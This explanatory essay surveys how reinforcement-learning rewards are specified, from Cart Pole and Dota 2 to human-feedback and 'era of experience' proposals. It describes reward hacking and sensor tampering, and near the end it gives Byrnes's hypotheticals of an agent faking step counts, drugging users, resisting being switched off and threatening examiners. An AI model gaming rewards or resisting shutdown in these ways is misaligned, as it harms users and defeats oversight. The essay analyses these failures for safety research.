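# Specifying rewards for agents that act in the real world

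## How rewards are written in simulated benchmarks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a number called reward. The agent observes its situation and chooses actions, and training changes it according to the results. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect, such as a chess program, a racing simulator or a real room. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or causes, and the designer is the person or team who decides what earns reward.

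A good move in a game may pay off only much later, so training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards counted for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps late adds only about 0.37 to the return. The designer chooses γ as well, and the choice affects what the agent learns to care about. While training an agent for the video game Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which stretched the time over which a future reward loses half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes.

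Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, which is something close to it that a computer can measure. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song et al., 2020) aimed for fast laps from a simulated racing car, but a lap time exists only once the lap is over, so it rewarded the agent for progress along the course. The agent drove faster than the fastest person in a dataset of more than 50,000 players. A proxy can also lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Some designers use a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge the agent's behaviour and gives that prediction as the reward.

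Most researchers never have to write a reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most published work reports results on established benchmarks, which come with reward functions already written. Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind, in *The Reward Problem* (2024), uses the title phrase for the question of where the reward comes from, as opposed to how to maximise it, and traces the rewards in several familiar benchmarks back to people.

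### Cart Pole

The simplest of these benchmarks is a balancing task that Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described in 1983. A free-swinging joint attaches an upright pole to a cart, which slides along a frictionless track. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. *Cart Pole*, the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, gives a reward of +1 for every step, including the last. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the centre of the cart reaches the edge of the display, or after 500 steps.

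Without discounting, a policy that drops the pole on step 20 therefore gets a return of 20, and one that keeps it up until the time limit gets 500. Gymnasium also offers an older reward for the same task, which is 0 while the pole stays up and −1 on the step when it falls.

| Reward rule | Falls on step 20 | Falls on step 400 | Still up at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step, no discounting | 20 | 400 | 500 |
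| +1 per step, γ = 0.99 | 18.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| −1 for falling, no discounting | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 for falling, γ = 0.99 | −0.83 | −0.02 | 0 |

The two pole-balancing rules differ in how they reward the agent before the pole falls. Without discounting, the older rule gives the same return whether the pole drops almost at once or stays up for 400 steps, so the agent has no reason to prefer the longer attempt. Discounting gives the longer attempt a higher return because its penalty comes later and counts less.

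The cart-pole environment counts a tilt of more than 12 degrees as failure, rewards a wobbling pole as much as a still one, and treats 500 steps as long enough (200 in an earlier version). Its designers chose these rules, which the physics of the cart does not determine. A pole at 13 degrees, for example, has not yet hit anything. The rules were easy to put into code because the simulator already stores the pole's angle, so the reward function only has to compare it with a limit.

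### Deciding who has won at Go

The designers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, needed only a couple of sentences to state its reward: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 on every move before the end. But Mathewson observes that this short description omits a prior decision, since the program must first be able to compute who won.

Human Go players usually stop before the board is full, once they agree which stones are dead and what the score would be if they carried on. The Go associations of Japan, Korea and China each have their own version of the rules. A program that learns by playing against itself can't rely on such an agreement, so programmers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta teaching text, recommends as short and precise. Each player scores one point for every stone of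 their colour on the board and one for every empty intersection that connects only to that colour.

In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, Go forum contributor lightvector explains why this kind of counting, known as area scoring, suits computers. Players can keep capturing dead stones until nothing is in dispute, and the extra moves do not change the result. A computer can then count the board without judging which stones were dead. Japanese scoring does not have this advantage. According to lightvector, AlphaGo used a variation on the Tromp-Taylor rules.

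In Go, an automatic count of the final board works well as a reward, but it can give the win to a different player than two people would. *SAI* (2019), which presents a Go program of that name, calls the final score "a surprisingly delicate construct" because the automatic count is typically wrong if both sides pass early, with dead stones still on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In some of the games KataGo lost, it passed in positions where a human might also have passed, thinking the game already won, but the automatic count gave the win to the attacker.

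### Paying for progress in Dota 2

When a reward arrives only at the end of a game, the agent has to work out which of its many moves earned it. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Abel and Herrmann (2025) illustrate it with chess in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. The plain reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A designer might add 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. They warn that such additions can change which behaviour is best. With these values, an agent that takes all eight pawns, both bishops and the queen and then draws earns 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.7, while an agent that wins quickly without captures earns only 1.

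OpenAI faced the problem on a larger scale with Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent, OpenAI Five, acted roughly 20,000 times in each. It beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) states the goal as winning against professionals, but the reward function assigned values to 21 different events. A hero received 5 for a win, 6 for the destruction of an enemy barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 for its own death. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which were already rewarded, and the penalty kept the total reward for a kill from growing too large.

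Heroes grow much stronger as the game goes on, so the late game produces more reward of every kind, and an agent trained on the raw numbers would neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5. They also subtracted the opposing side's average reward, so that the two sides could not both gain by cooperating. They wrote most of the reward function at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

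Shaped rewards seem to have mattered more for the speed of learning than for making it possible. OpenAI had tried rewarding an earlier agent, which played a one-against-one version of the game, only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, stalled for a while in the middle of training, and ended at a skill rating of 70, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. Mathewson cites this result in discussing the five-hero agent, but the five-hero test came later. In that small-scale run with the win-or-lose reward, Berner and colleagues were surprised to find that the agent learned to beat a hand-scripted opponent consistently, though it needed far more data and played the opening less well.

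Winning is also a weak check on an agent's reward function. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that a version of its Dota 2 system had beaten good amateur teams despite a bug that gave it a large negative reward for reaching level 25, an achievement in the game.

### Rewriting the reward in Gran Turismo

Sony's designers revised the reward for their racing agent, GT Sophy, because of what they saw on the track. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, began with the progress reward of Fuchs and colleagues and added penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or letting the tyres slip. This produced superhuman lap times on an empty track, but in traffic the agent learned to follow a sufficiently fast opponent rather than race it, because following earned plenty of progress reward and overtaking risked a crash.

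The team added a passing reward that increased for each metre the agent gained on any rival between 20 metres behind it and 40 metres in front, and decreased by the same amount for each metre it lost. Without the decrease, the agent could have gained reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car. The team switched the passing reward off in two difficult sequences of corners on one circuit, to discourage the agent from cutting across the corners to collect it.

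Courtesy was harder to specify than speed. In competitive Gran Turismo, human stewards review collisions and decide who deserves a penalty, using ambiguous rules and a lot of context. The agent's data from the game showed that two cars had touched, but not who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for assigning blame, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for those that looked unacceptable. On the fastest circuit, raising the general penalty made the agent timid, so the team added a term for unsporting contact there. A later paper, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), lists eight reward terms in the version of Sophy it uses for comparison, including "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault".

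After training, a committee used rankings, plots and videos to choose which saved policies to race, and test drivers reported how the candidates felt to drive against. GT Sophy lost its first team event against top human drivers, in July 2021, by 86 points to 70. Its developers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52, but because so much had changed at once, it is unclear how much the rewards contributed.

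### The boat that did not finish

Sometimes a designer does not notice that the reward differs from the intended task until the agent exploits the difference. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players are meant to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used the score as the reward, on the assumption that it would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, but the score was a poor measure of success in the race. This became one of the best-known examples of reward hacking.

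### A tidy kitchen

In each of these projects, from the 1983 balancing task to the 2022 racing agent, the program already stored the relevant quantities, and the designer could change the reward and rerun the training. But, as Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world". Suppose someone wants a household robot to leave a kitchen tidy. The reward might begin with a line such as `reward = 1 if kitchen_is_tidy() else 0`, and all of the difficulty would lie in writing `kitchen_is_tidy()`. In Cart Pole, the equivalent function compares an angle with 12 degrees. A kitchen has no variable for tidiness, so the designer must choose a sensor and a calculation to use instead.

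Suppose a kitchen robot earns more reward the fewer objects a camera counts on the worktop. It could earn full reward by sweeping the crockery into the bin. If the designer added a penalty for using the bin, the robot could put dirty pans in the cupboards. Scales under the shelves would detect a pan but not whether it had been washed, and neither scales nor a camera could settle whether a half-finished jigsaw on the table is clutter. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a smaller task. An agent meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the reward would also have to require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to be aligned. A reward for tidying a kitchen would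 have to cover many more objects. The robot could also reach the camera and interfere with it. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent in a simulator normally cannot alter its task specification, but in the real world the specification is physically stored somewhere, and the agent may be able to tamper with it.

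## The argument for acting early while people watch

People can usually tell at a glance whether a kitchen is tidy, even if they couldn't write the function `kitchen_is_tidy()`. Mathewson therefore recommends that agents start acting in the real world early, while people watch and say what they think, and that training turn those opinions into reward.

### The argument step by step

Mathewson does not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

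1. In research environments, people decide what good behaviour is and write a reward function to measure it. Mathewson knows of no exception and asks readers to point one out.
2. Nobody programs the real world, so nobody can write a reward into it in the same way.
3. What researchers ultimately want is agents that behave intelligently in the real world, and people are the judges of whether they do.
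4. Researchers should optimise for what they ultimately want from the start.
5. So agents should act in the real world soon, and people should observe them, either as they act or afterwards.

He adds that the best tasks are those where people can easily voice an opinion about the agent's behaviour but would struggle to put that opinion into code. He concedes that coding the opinion might be better when it is easy to do and an agent that maximised the coded reward would behave intelligently.

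This concession narrows the argument considerably. A fallen pole is easy to recognise and to code, so Cart Pole needs no spectator. A clock can measure a difference of a hundredth of a second between two racing laps, which a spectator could not see. A spectator helps with tasks like the tidy kitchen, where success is easy to judge by watching but hard to code. The argument is of little use for tasks where success is hard both to code and to judge by watching, such as planning a city's water supply for the next thirty years. That is awkward, because Mathewson thinks the reward problem matters most for problems that people do not know how to solve themselves. People can often, but not always, recognise a solution they could not have found, such as the answer to a crossword clue.

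Mathewson presents the proposal as applying "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 essay arguing that building human ideas about thinking into AI systems fails in the long run. On this view, researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand. People would still supply the judgement by ranking attempts, describing what an agent achieved or naming a goal, and a reward model would turn their answers into numbers.

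### Three meanings of a reward that nobody can change

Mathewson asks how to proceed when researchers "do not have access to change the reward function" of the real world. The phrase could mean three things, each needing a different remedy.

The real world provides no reward signal. A robot working in a kitchen, for example, receives no number, so there is no reward to edit. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its experiments, which compare ways of generating reward functions. The experiments could use a benchmark's true reward function, but in real use no such function would exist, and a human stakeholder would have to describe the goal.

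The designer of a kitchen robot can still install a program that computes a reward from camera images, and can rewrite it every evening. People who deploy reinforcement learning routinely do this. According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), much of the work on real systems goes into formulating the reward function, partly because most systems have to minimize several quantities at once.

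The phrase could also describe a reward function that the designer fixed before deployment and that doesn't account for situations that come up later. A robot that earns reward for clear worktops may do well until the family gets a cat that likes to sleep on them. The designer can revise the function only after somebody notices the problem.

Third, the designer may lose the ability to correct an agent while it is running. The agent may act faster than anyone can respond, it may have no off switch, or the person at the controls may not be paying attention. A better reward function would not help, because nobody could install it in time.

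Mathewson argues from the literal meaning, that the world has no reward function to edit. He nearly addresses the problem of unforeseen cases when he asks for methods that keep adapting as people's preferences shift. But his proposal depends on designers still being able to correct the robot, since an opinion given after the robot has finished is useful only if somebody can retrain it.

The world doesn't supply a reward, so people have to, but they can do so while the agent is still in a simulator. Stewards and test drivers, for example, judged GT Sophy's sportsmanship inside a video game. The need for people to watch is therefore a reason to act in the real world only if a simulator leaves out something people care about. This is plausible for tasks that involve other people. *Trial without Error* (2017), which studies human overseers who intervene to prevent an agent's catastrophic mistakes,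 observes that it is hard to simulate how a person would change strategy in response to an AI system, and that tasks involving human interaction are also the ones where safety matters most.

### Replies to other researchers

Some of Mathewson's colleagues object that reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms, so any reward will do. He answers that nobody can claim an algorithm works for every reward after testing it only on rewards the testers designed themselves. His colleagues reply that it is better to start with simple rewards in isolated settings. He says such toy problems are misleading because they encourage work on kinds of reward that are very unlikely to occur in the real world.

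This is a good answer to claims of generality, but it does not make benchmarks useless. Mathewson grants that researchers can compare different agents fairly against a single standard when the reward belongs to the environment. They lose that standard when each agent has its own reward.

Others ask why nobody puts the same question to researchers in supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Mathewson replies that those labels have mostly come from people too, and that supervised learning researchers examine their sources more carefully, through published documents that describe each dataset and model.

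He responds to the suggestion that designing rewards is someone else's job by asking whose job it is. He thinks the people who train an agent should feel responsible for the reward that produced its behaviour. He also wants them to ask who chooses the reward and who has to live with the result, especially when these are different people. A later forum post, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, similarly complains that the people working hardest on human-level reinforcement learning agents give the reward function far too little thought.

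### Rewards that evolve inside the agent

Reward can come from sources other than people who are watching. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out that animals receive no reward from the outside world. Food is an object, and the signal that makes eating it rewarding arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. The paper therefore places the critic, the component that turns events into reward, inside the organism. Evolution shaped the critic over many generations, and the individual animal learns from the rewards the critic produces.

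To make this precise, they introduce a fitness function F, which gives a score to an agent's whole life. The best reward function is the one whose agents achieve the highest fitness on average:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random from those it might face, and E is the average over many such lives. This involves two nested searches. During its life, each agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. An outer search, which could be evolution or a computer program, tries different reward functions and keeps the one whose agents end up fittest.

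Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. An agent that ate was not hungry for one step, and its fitness rose by 1. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

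| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. That row penalised thirst by 0.04, even though fitness counted only eating, and agents trained on it learned to go back and forth between the water and the food. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only one penalised thirst. The penalty had to be set carefully, because some reward functions made agents avoid thirst so strongly that they ate too little.

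This result counts against one step in Mathewson's argument, that researchers should optimise from the start for what they ultimately want. In the grid, agents rewarded only for eating ate less than agents that also had a reason to drink. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports a similar result from a different search method, which found reward functions that improved learning over the task's natural reward. An agent with limited time to learn may do better with a reward that differs from its designer's real aim.

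Mathewson considers evolved rewards a reasonable approach but expects them to take a long time. An experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives an idea of how long. The agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through its life. The best reward function in that version favoured opening boxes, so agents practised before there was any food to find. To find such rewards, the researchers evaluated 54,000 candidates and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. With lifetimes of 10,000 steps, that makes 108 billion steps for a single setting of the learning algorithm. A physical robot taking one step per second would need about 3,400 years. The search for a reward function therefore depends on a fast simulator, which is missing for a real kitchen.

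Running the search on real machines would also be dangerous. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) gives the example of a robot that damages itself because its evolved way of exploring does not suit a new environment. The paper suggests that safe exploration may be impossible without some form of human oversight.

Evolution does not remove the designer either. In the grid, the researchers chose eating as the measure of success. Mathewson asks where an artificial agent's basic drives would come from. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx raises a similar regress against the view that reward is the satisfaction of an agent's acquired goals. If the agent learned those goals, something must already have guided the learning. Mathewson expects people to remain the final judges of whether evolved behaviour is intelligent or interesting.

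### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Acting early makes sense only if early mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and Mathewson does not argue that they do. He says only that people's answers might help to guide an agent's exploration safely. Yet a learning agent has to try actions whose results it does not understand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, contrasts an Atari game, where a bad choice loses some points, with a robot helicopter that can fly into the ground. A spectator's opinion after a crash may improve the next helicopter but cannot recover the one that crashed.

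*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the simplest form of the problem, which it calls "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, and if it tries one to find out, it may be stuck with low reward. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good outcome here without a further assumption, such as a reset button, prior knowledge or outside help.

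They then consider an agent that can ask for help from a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do in the current situation. The agent asks when a situation looks unlike those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it has learned. They prove that, over time, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and it asks less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent.

The guarantee is weak in complicated settings. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall after T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound after a million steps is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. If each step is worth at most 1, the second figure is more than half of the most the agent could have earned. Describing a kitchen would take far more than ten numbers. The proof also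 assumes that the agent observes its situation completely and can measure exactly how unfamiliar it is. Plaut and colleagues call measuring unfamiliarity a major open problem.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the mentor a larger role. They point out that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their agent expects high rewards from familiar situations and treats unfamiliar ones as possible disasters. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted reward falls too low, and at random moments to learn from what the mentor does. They prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor, and that it does not cause any kind of event that can be described simply unless a mentor has caused one first.

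The random handovers slowly become rarer. After t steps, the chance of starting one is t^(−1/3), and it lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps the agent acts alone for about 100 steps at a time and the mentor then takes over for about 230, so the mentor is in charge roughly 70 per cent of the time. After a billion steps, the mentor is still in charge about a quarter of the time. These schedules were chosen for a proof, and a practical system could use others, but they show how much supervision such a guarantee can require.

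In both designs, the agent gets help before it does anything irreversible. A spectator who can take the controls might provide that help, but someone who reviews a recording the next day cannot. Mathewson nevertheless treats watching during the interaction and watching afterwards as alternatives.

Caution is of limited use to an agent without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act and collect a safe reward of zero. If everything the agent encounters is far from its past experience, it has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile.

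### Exposing the agent in stages

Defenders of early action can reply that safeguards can limit the damage, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes several. An agent can start from human demonstrations, learn about dangers in simulation and then behave more cautiously in the real world. It can also explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. For example, if a quadcopter explores high above the ground, a person or another program has time to rescue it. The kitchen robot could begin with plastic plates in a test kitchen where the gas is off.

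*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of organising this over a longer period. The agent learns during one deployment, then people analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next. The survey concentrates on systems that interact with people, such as phone apps that decide when to send a health prompt. Even in these systems, a small mistake can have permanent effects. A user who receives too many badly timed prompts may delete the app, and the agent can then no longer help that user or learn from their responses.

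Staged exposure answers the objection when someone can say in advance which mistakes are acceptable. That requires some of the coding that Mathewson hoped to avoid, but it is usually easier, since "stay ten metres above the ground" is simpler to write than a definition of good flying. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that such rules work well only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is less likely for an agent that runs a power grid.

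### Watchers who do not see

The argument also depends on observers noticing what matters. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examine two fatal crashes in which a person was in position to intervene. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the 2016 crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, the car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but relied on it too much to be ready.

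These cases show that a person assigned to watch a system may not be watching, particularly when the system works well most of the time. An agent may also act too often or too quickly for anyone to check its actions. The cases do not test Mathewson's proposal as a whole, because neither car was learning from its watcher's opinions.

Attentive observers can miss things too. If the robot pushes the mess under a rug, a person at the door sees a clean floor and approves. If it puts raw chicken on the shelf above the salad, the kitchen looks tidy, but the family falls ill two days later. The main rival to Mathewson's proposal is to measure rewards from consequences, which here would mean waiting for the illness and basing the reward on it instead of asking the observer.

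### Agents that never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, also want agents to learn in the real world, but for another reason. They observe that most agents stop learning once they are deployed. AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and GT Sophy, for example, all competed with fixed policies. They argue that an agent should keep learning whenever it is too limited to find the best policy for its environment and still receives a reward signal after deployment. They call this "measurable deployment". It excludes a checkers program that has provably solved the game, because further learning could not improve its results.

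Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the world keeps changing around a deployed agent. The agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. Outside causes such as the seasons, new regulations and ageing hardware also change it. The people in charge may change their goals. Finally, the agent meets situations that never came up in training, because the world is far more complex than anything it can represent. A fixed policy therefore gets worse until somebody retrains it. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, the fixed policy eventually fails, while an agent that continues to learn keeps up its performance. They cite the code editor Cursor and the ride service Lyft as already using continual learning.

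A policy that keeps changing after release raises a safety concern, because engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly beforehand. Behdin and colleagues respond that a fixed policy is not a safe alternative, because in a changing world it either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. This is a fair reason not to trust old tests, but it doesn't establish that a policy that rewrites itself is safer. Tests of such a policy also go out of date, because the policy changes as well as the world. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that engineers can switch on if the agent behaves unexpectedly.

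The argument depends on a reliable reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases in which a reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and give clicks, revenue and accepted code suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. Being easy to collect doesn't make these signals reliable. The score in CoastRunners was available throughout the race, and an agent trained on it learned to drive the boat in circles. Changing goals make the problem worse. If a news site decides that it wants well-informed readers instead of frequent visitors, an agent that keeps learning from clicks will get steadily better at the old goal until somebody replaces the signal.

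Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the reward signal is sometimes missing. In their example, instruments score everything a robot vacuum cleaner does in the factory, but it gets only occasional feedback in a home. An agent can train a reward model to fill the gaps, but they concede that the mathematical guarantees for doing so do not extend to the open-ended settings they have in mind. To keep learning, a household robot would still need someone to look at the floor and say whether it is clean.

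## Measured outcomes as an alternative to human judgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) agree with Mathewson that agents should learn by acting in the world, but they would base rewards on the measured results of an agent's actions rather than on people's opinions of those actions. A kitchen robot might lose reward for each broken plate and each case of food poisoning, regardless of what a person at the door thought of the kitchen.

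Silver used to head reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo. He and Sutton divide the history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards. In the era of human data, language models learned from text people had written and from people's ratings of their answers. These models can do many more kinds of task, but Silver and Sutton think AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. They want an "era of experience" to restore it. Their early example of this era is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which is software that checks each step of a proof.

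### Why prejudgement limits an agent

Silver and Sutton use the term "prejudgement" for a person's judgement of an action before its consequences are known. For example, an expert might rate a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton argue that rewards based on prejudgement usually limit how well an agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

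Suppose a trainer scores exercise plans out of 10 and distrusts short, intense sessions. The agent proposes a plan of such sessions that would help the user more than any other plan. The trainer gives it a 3, so the agent becomes less likely to propose it again. Further training makes the agent better at predicting the trainer's preferences, and nobody finds out that the plan would have worked.

Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent trained to match expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in Newton's terms. They add that people moved beyond each such way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas, and that agents would have to do the same.

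A rater may recognise a good solution that they could not have found, so Silver and Sutton claim more than their argument supports when they write that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their argument is strongest for actions whose value is hard to see until somebody tries them, such as medical advice or a proposed experiment.

### What counts as a grounded reward

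A grounded reward is a signal that comes from the environment as a consequence of what the agent did. The contrast is easiest to see with the same goal in both columns:

| Goal | Prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| A better cake | A baker approves the recipe | Someone eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty |
| Learning Spanish | A teacher rates the lesson plan | The student's exam results |
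| Getting fitter | A trainer rates the exercise plan | Resting heart rate, sleep and activity |
| A stronger material | A scientist rates the proposed experiment | Measured tensile strength |

When a person eats a cake made from an agent's recipe and reports how it tasted, the report is a human opinion. Silver and Sutton still count it as grounded, because the person is part of the agent's environment and the report measures an effect of the recipe. If the same person had only read the recipe and said it sounded delicious, that would be prejudgement. Silver and Sutton compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience although much of its experience involves people.

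This brings their view closer to Mathewson's than it first appears. Someone who inspects the kitchen after the robot has finished is reporting a consequence when they say how the room looks, but prejudging when they say whether the food will make anyone ill. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is similarly ambiguous, since a user can press it after reading medical advice but before following it.

Silver and Sutton also count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, so a grounded signal does not have to be physical. Their list of possible signals includes profit, sales and likes, which an agent could game in the same way as the score in CoastRunners.

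Many consequences take a long time to arrive. If an agent teaches Spanish with one step per day and a discount factor γ of 0.99, an exam result a year away counts for only about 2.6 per cent of its value, so the designer would need a γ much closer to 1. The agent must also work out which of several hundred lessons helped. Silver and Sutton mention that a new drug needs trials, which take time, and they think this could slow AI that improves itself. The same delay would slow an agent's ordinary learning.

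### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton think that maximising even one grounded signal might produce broadly capable intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. But an agent that only maximised step counts would not help someone who wanted to learn Spanish. They therefore sketch a way for users to direct the agent, and say there may be others.

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
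2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, picks out or combines the relevant measurements, and produces one number, the reward.
3. The agent learns a policy that earns a high return from that reward.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network accordingly.
5. The agent continues learning from the adjusted reward.

They describe this in words as "bi-level optimisation", meaning one maximisation inside another. Let x₁, x₂, … be the measurements at each step, w the adjustable numbers in the network, and r_w the reward function they produce. The inner maximisation chooses the agent's policy:

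π_w = the policy π that maximises E[r_w(x₁) + γr_w(x₂) + γ²r_w(x₃) + …]

The outer maximisation chooses the reward function:

w* = the w that maximises E[U(π_w)]

Here U(π_w) is the user's satisfaction with an agent that follows π_w. Singh, Lewis and Barto's nested search for evolved rewards has the same form, with fitness instead of satisfaction.

The fitness goal shows how the levels interact. Suppose the agent can recommend a hard or a moderate exercise plan, and the reward is a weighted sum of three daily measurements. The numbers are illustrative.

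| | Hard plan | Moderate plan |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate, beats below 70 | 10 | 6 |
| Hours of sleep | 6 | 8 |
| Steps, in thousands | 14 | 9 |
| Reward with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Reward with weights 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1 | 12.4 | 14.1 |

With the original weights, the hard plan scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 = 9.2, so the agent recommends it. After two weeks the user is exhausted and reports a satisfaction of 4 out of 10. Training then raises the weight on sleep and lowers the weight on steps. The agent now recommends the moderate plan, the user reports 8, and training keeps the new weights.

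The outer level has to rely on the user's satisfaction because the rewards can't be used to tell which weights are better. For example, doubling every weight would double the agent's reward without changing its recommendation or helping the user.

Silver and Sutton hope that a little feedback from people could guide a great deal of learning by the agent itself. A user who answers once a week gives only 52 ratings a year, whereas Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in their box-opening experiment. Those ratings may be enough to set three weights, but a neural network has many more, so it would need a good deal of training on fitness before the first user arrived.

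### How an agent could game the signals

Steven Byrnes (2025) published the most detailed criticism within weeks, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, studies agents of this kind and also wrote the post about the neglect of reward function design. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will rely much more on reinforcement learning, but he thinks their rewards would make it dangerous.

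For each proposed reward, Byrnes asks how a resourceful agent could score well without doing what the user wanted. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

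Suppose that, in the fitness example, the paint shaker registers 100,000 steps while the user sits at home, and other devices record eight hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 70. This earns a reward of 34 under the original weights and 22 under the revised ones, beating both honest plans in each case. For the moderate plan to win, the weight on steps would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.013, and walking would then add very little to the reward.

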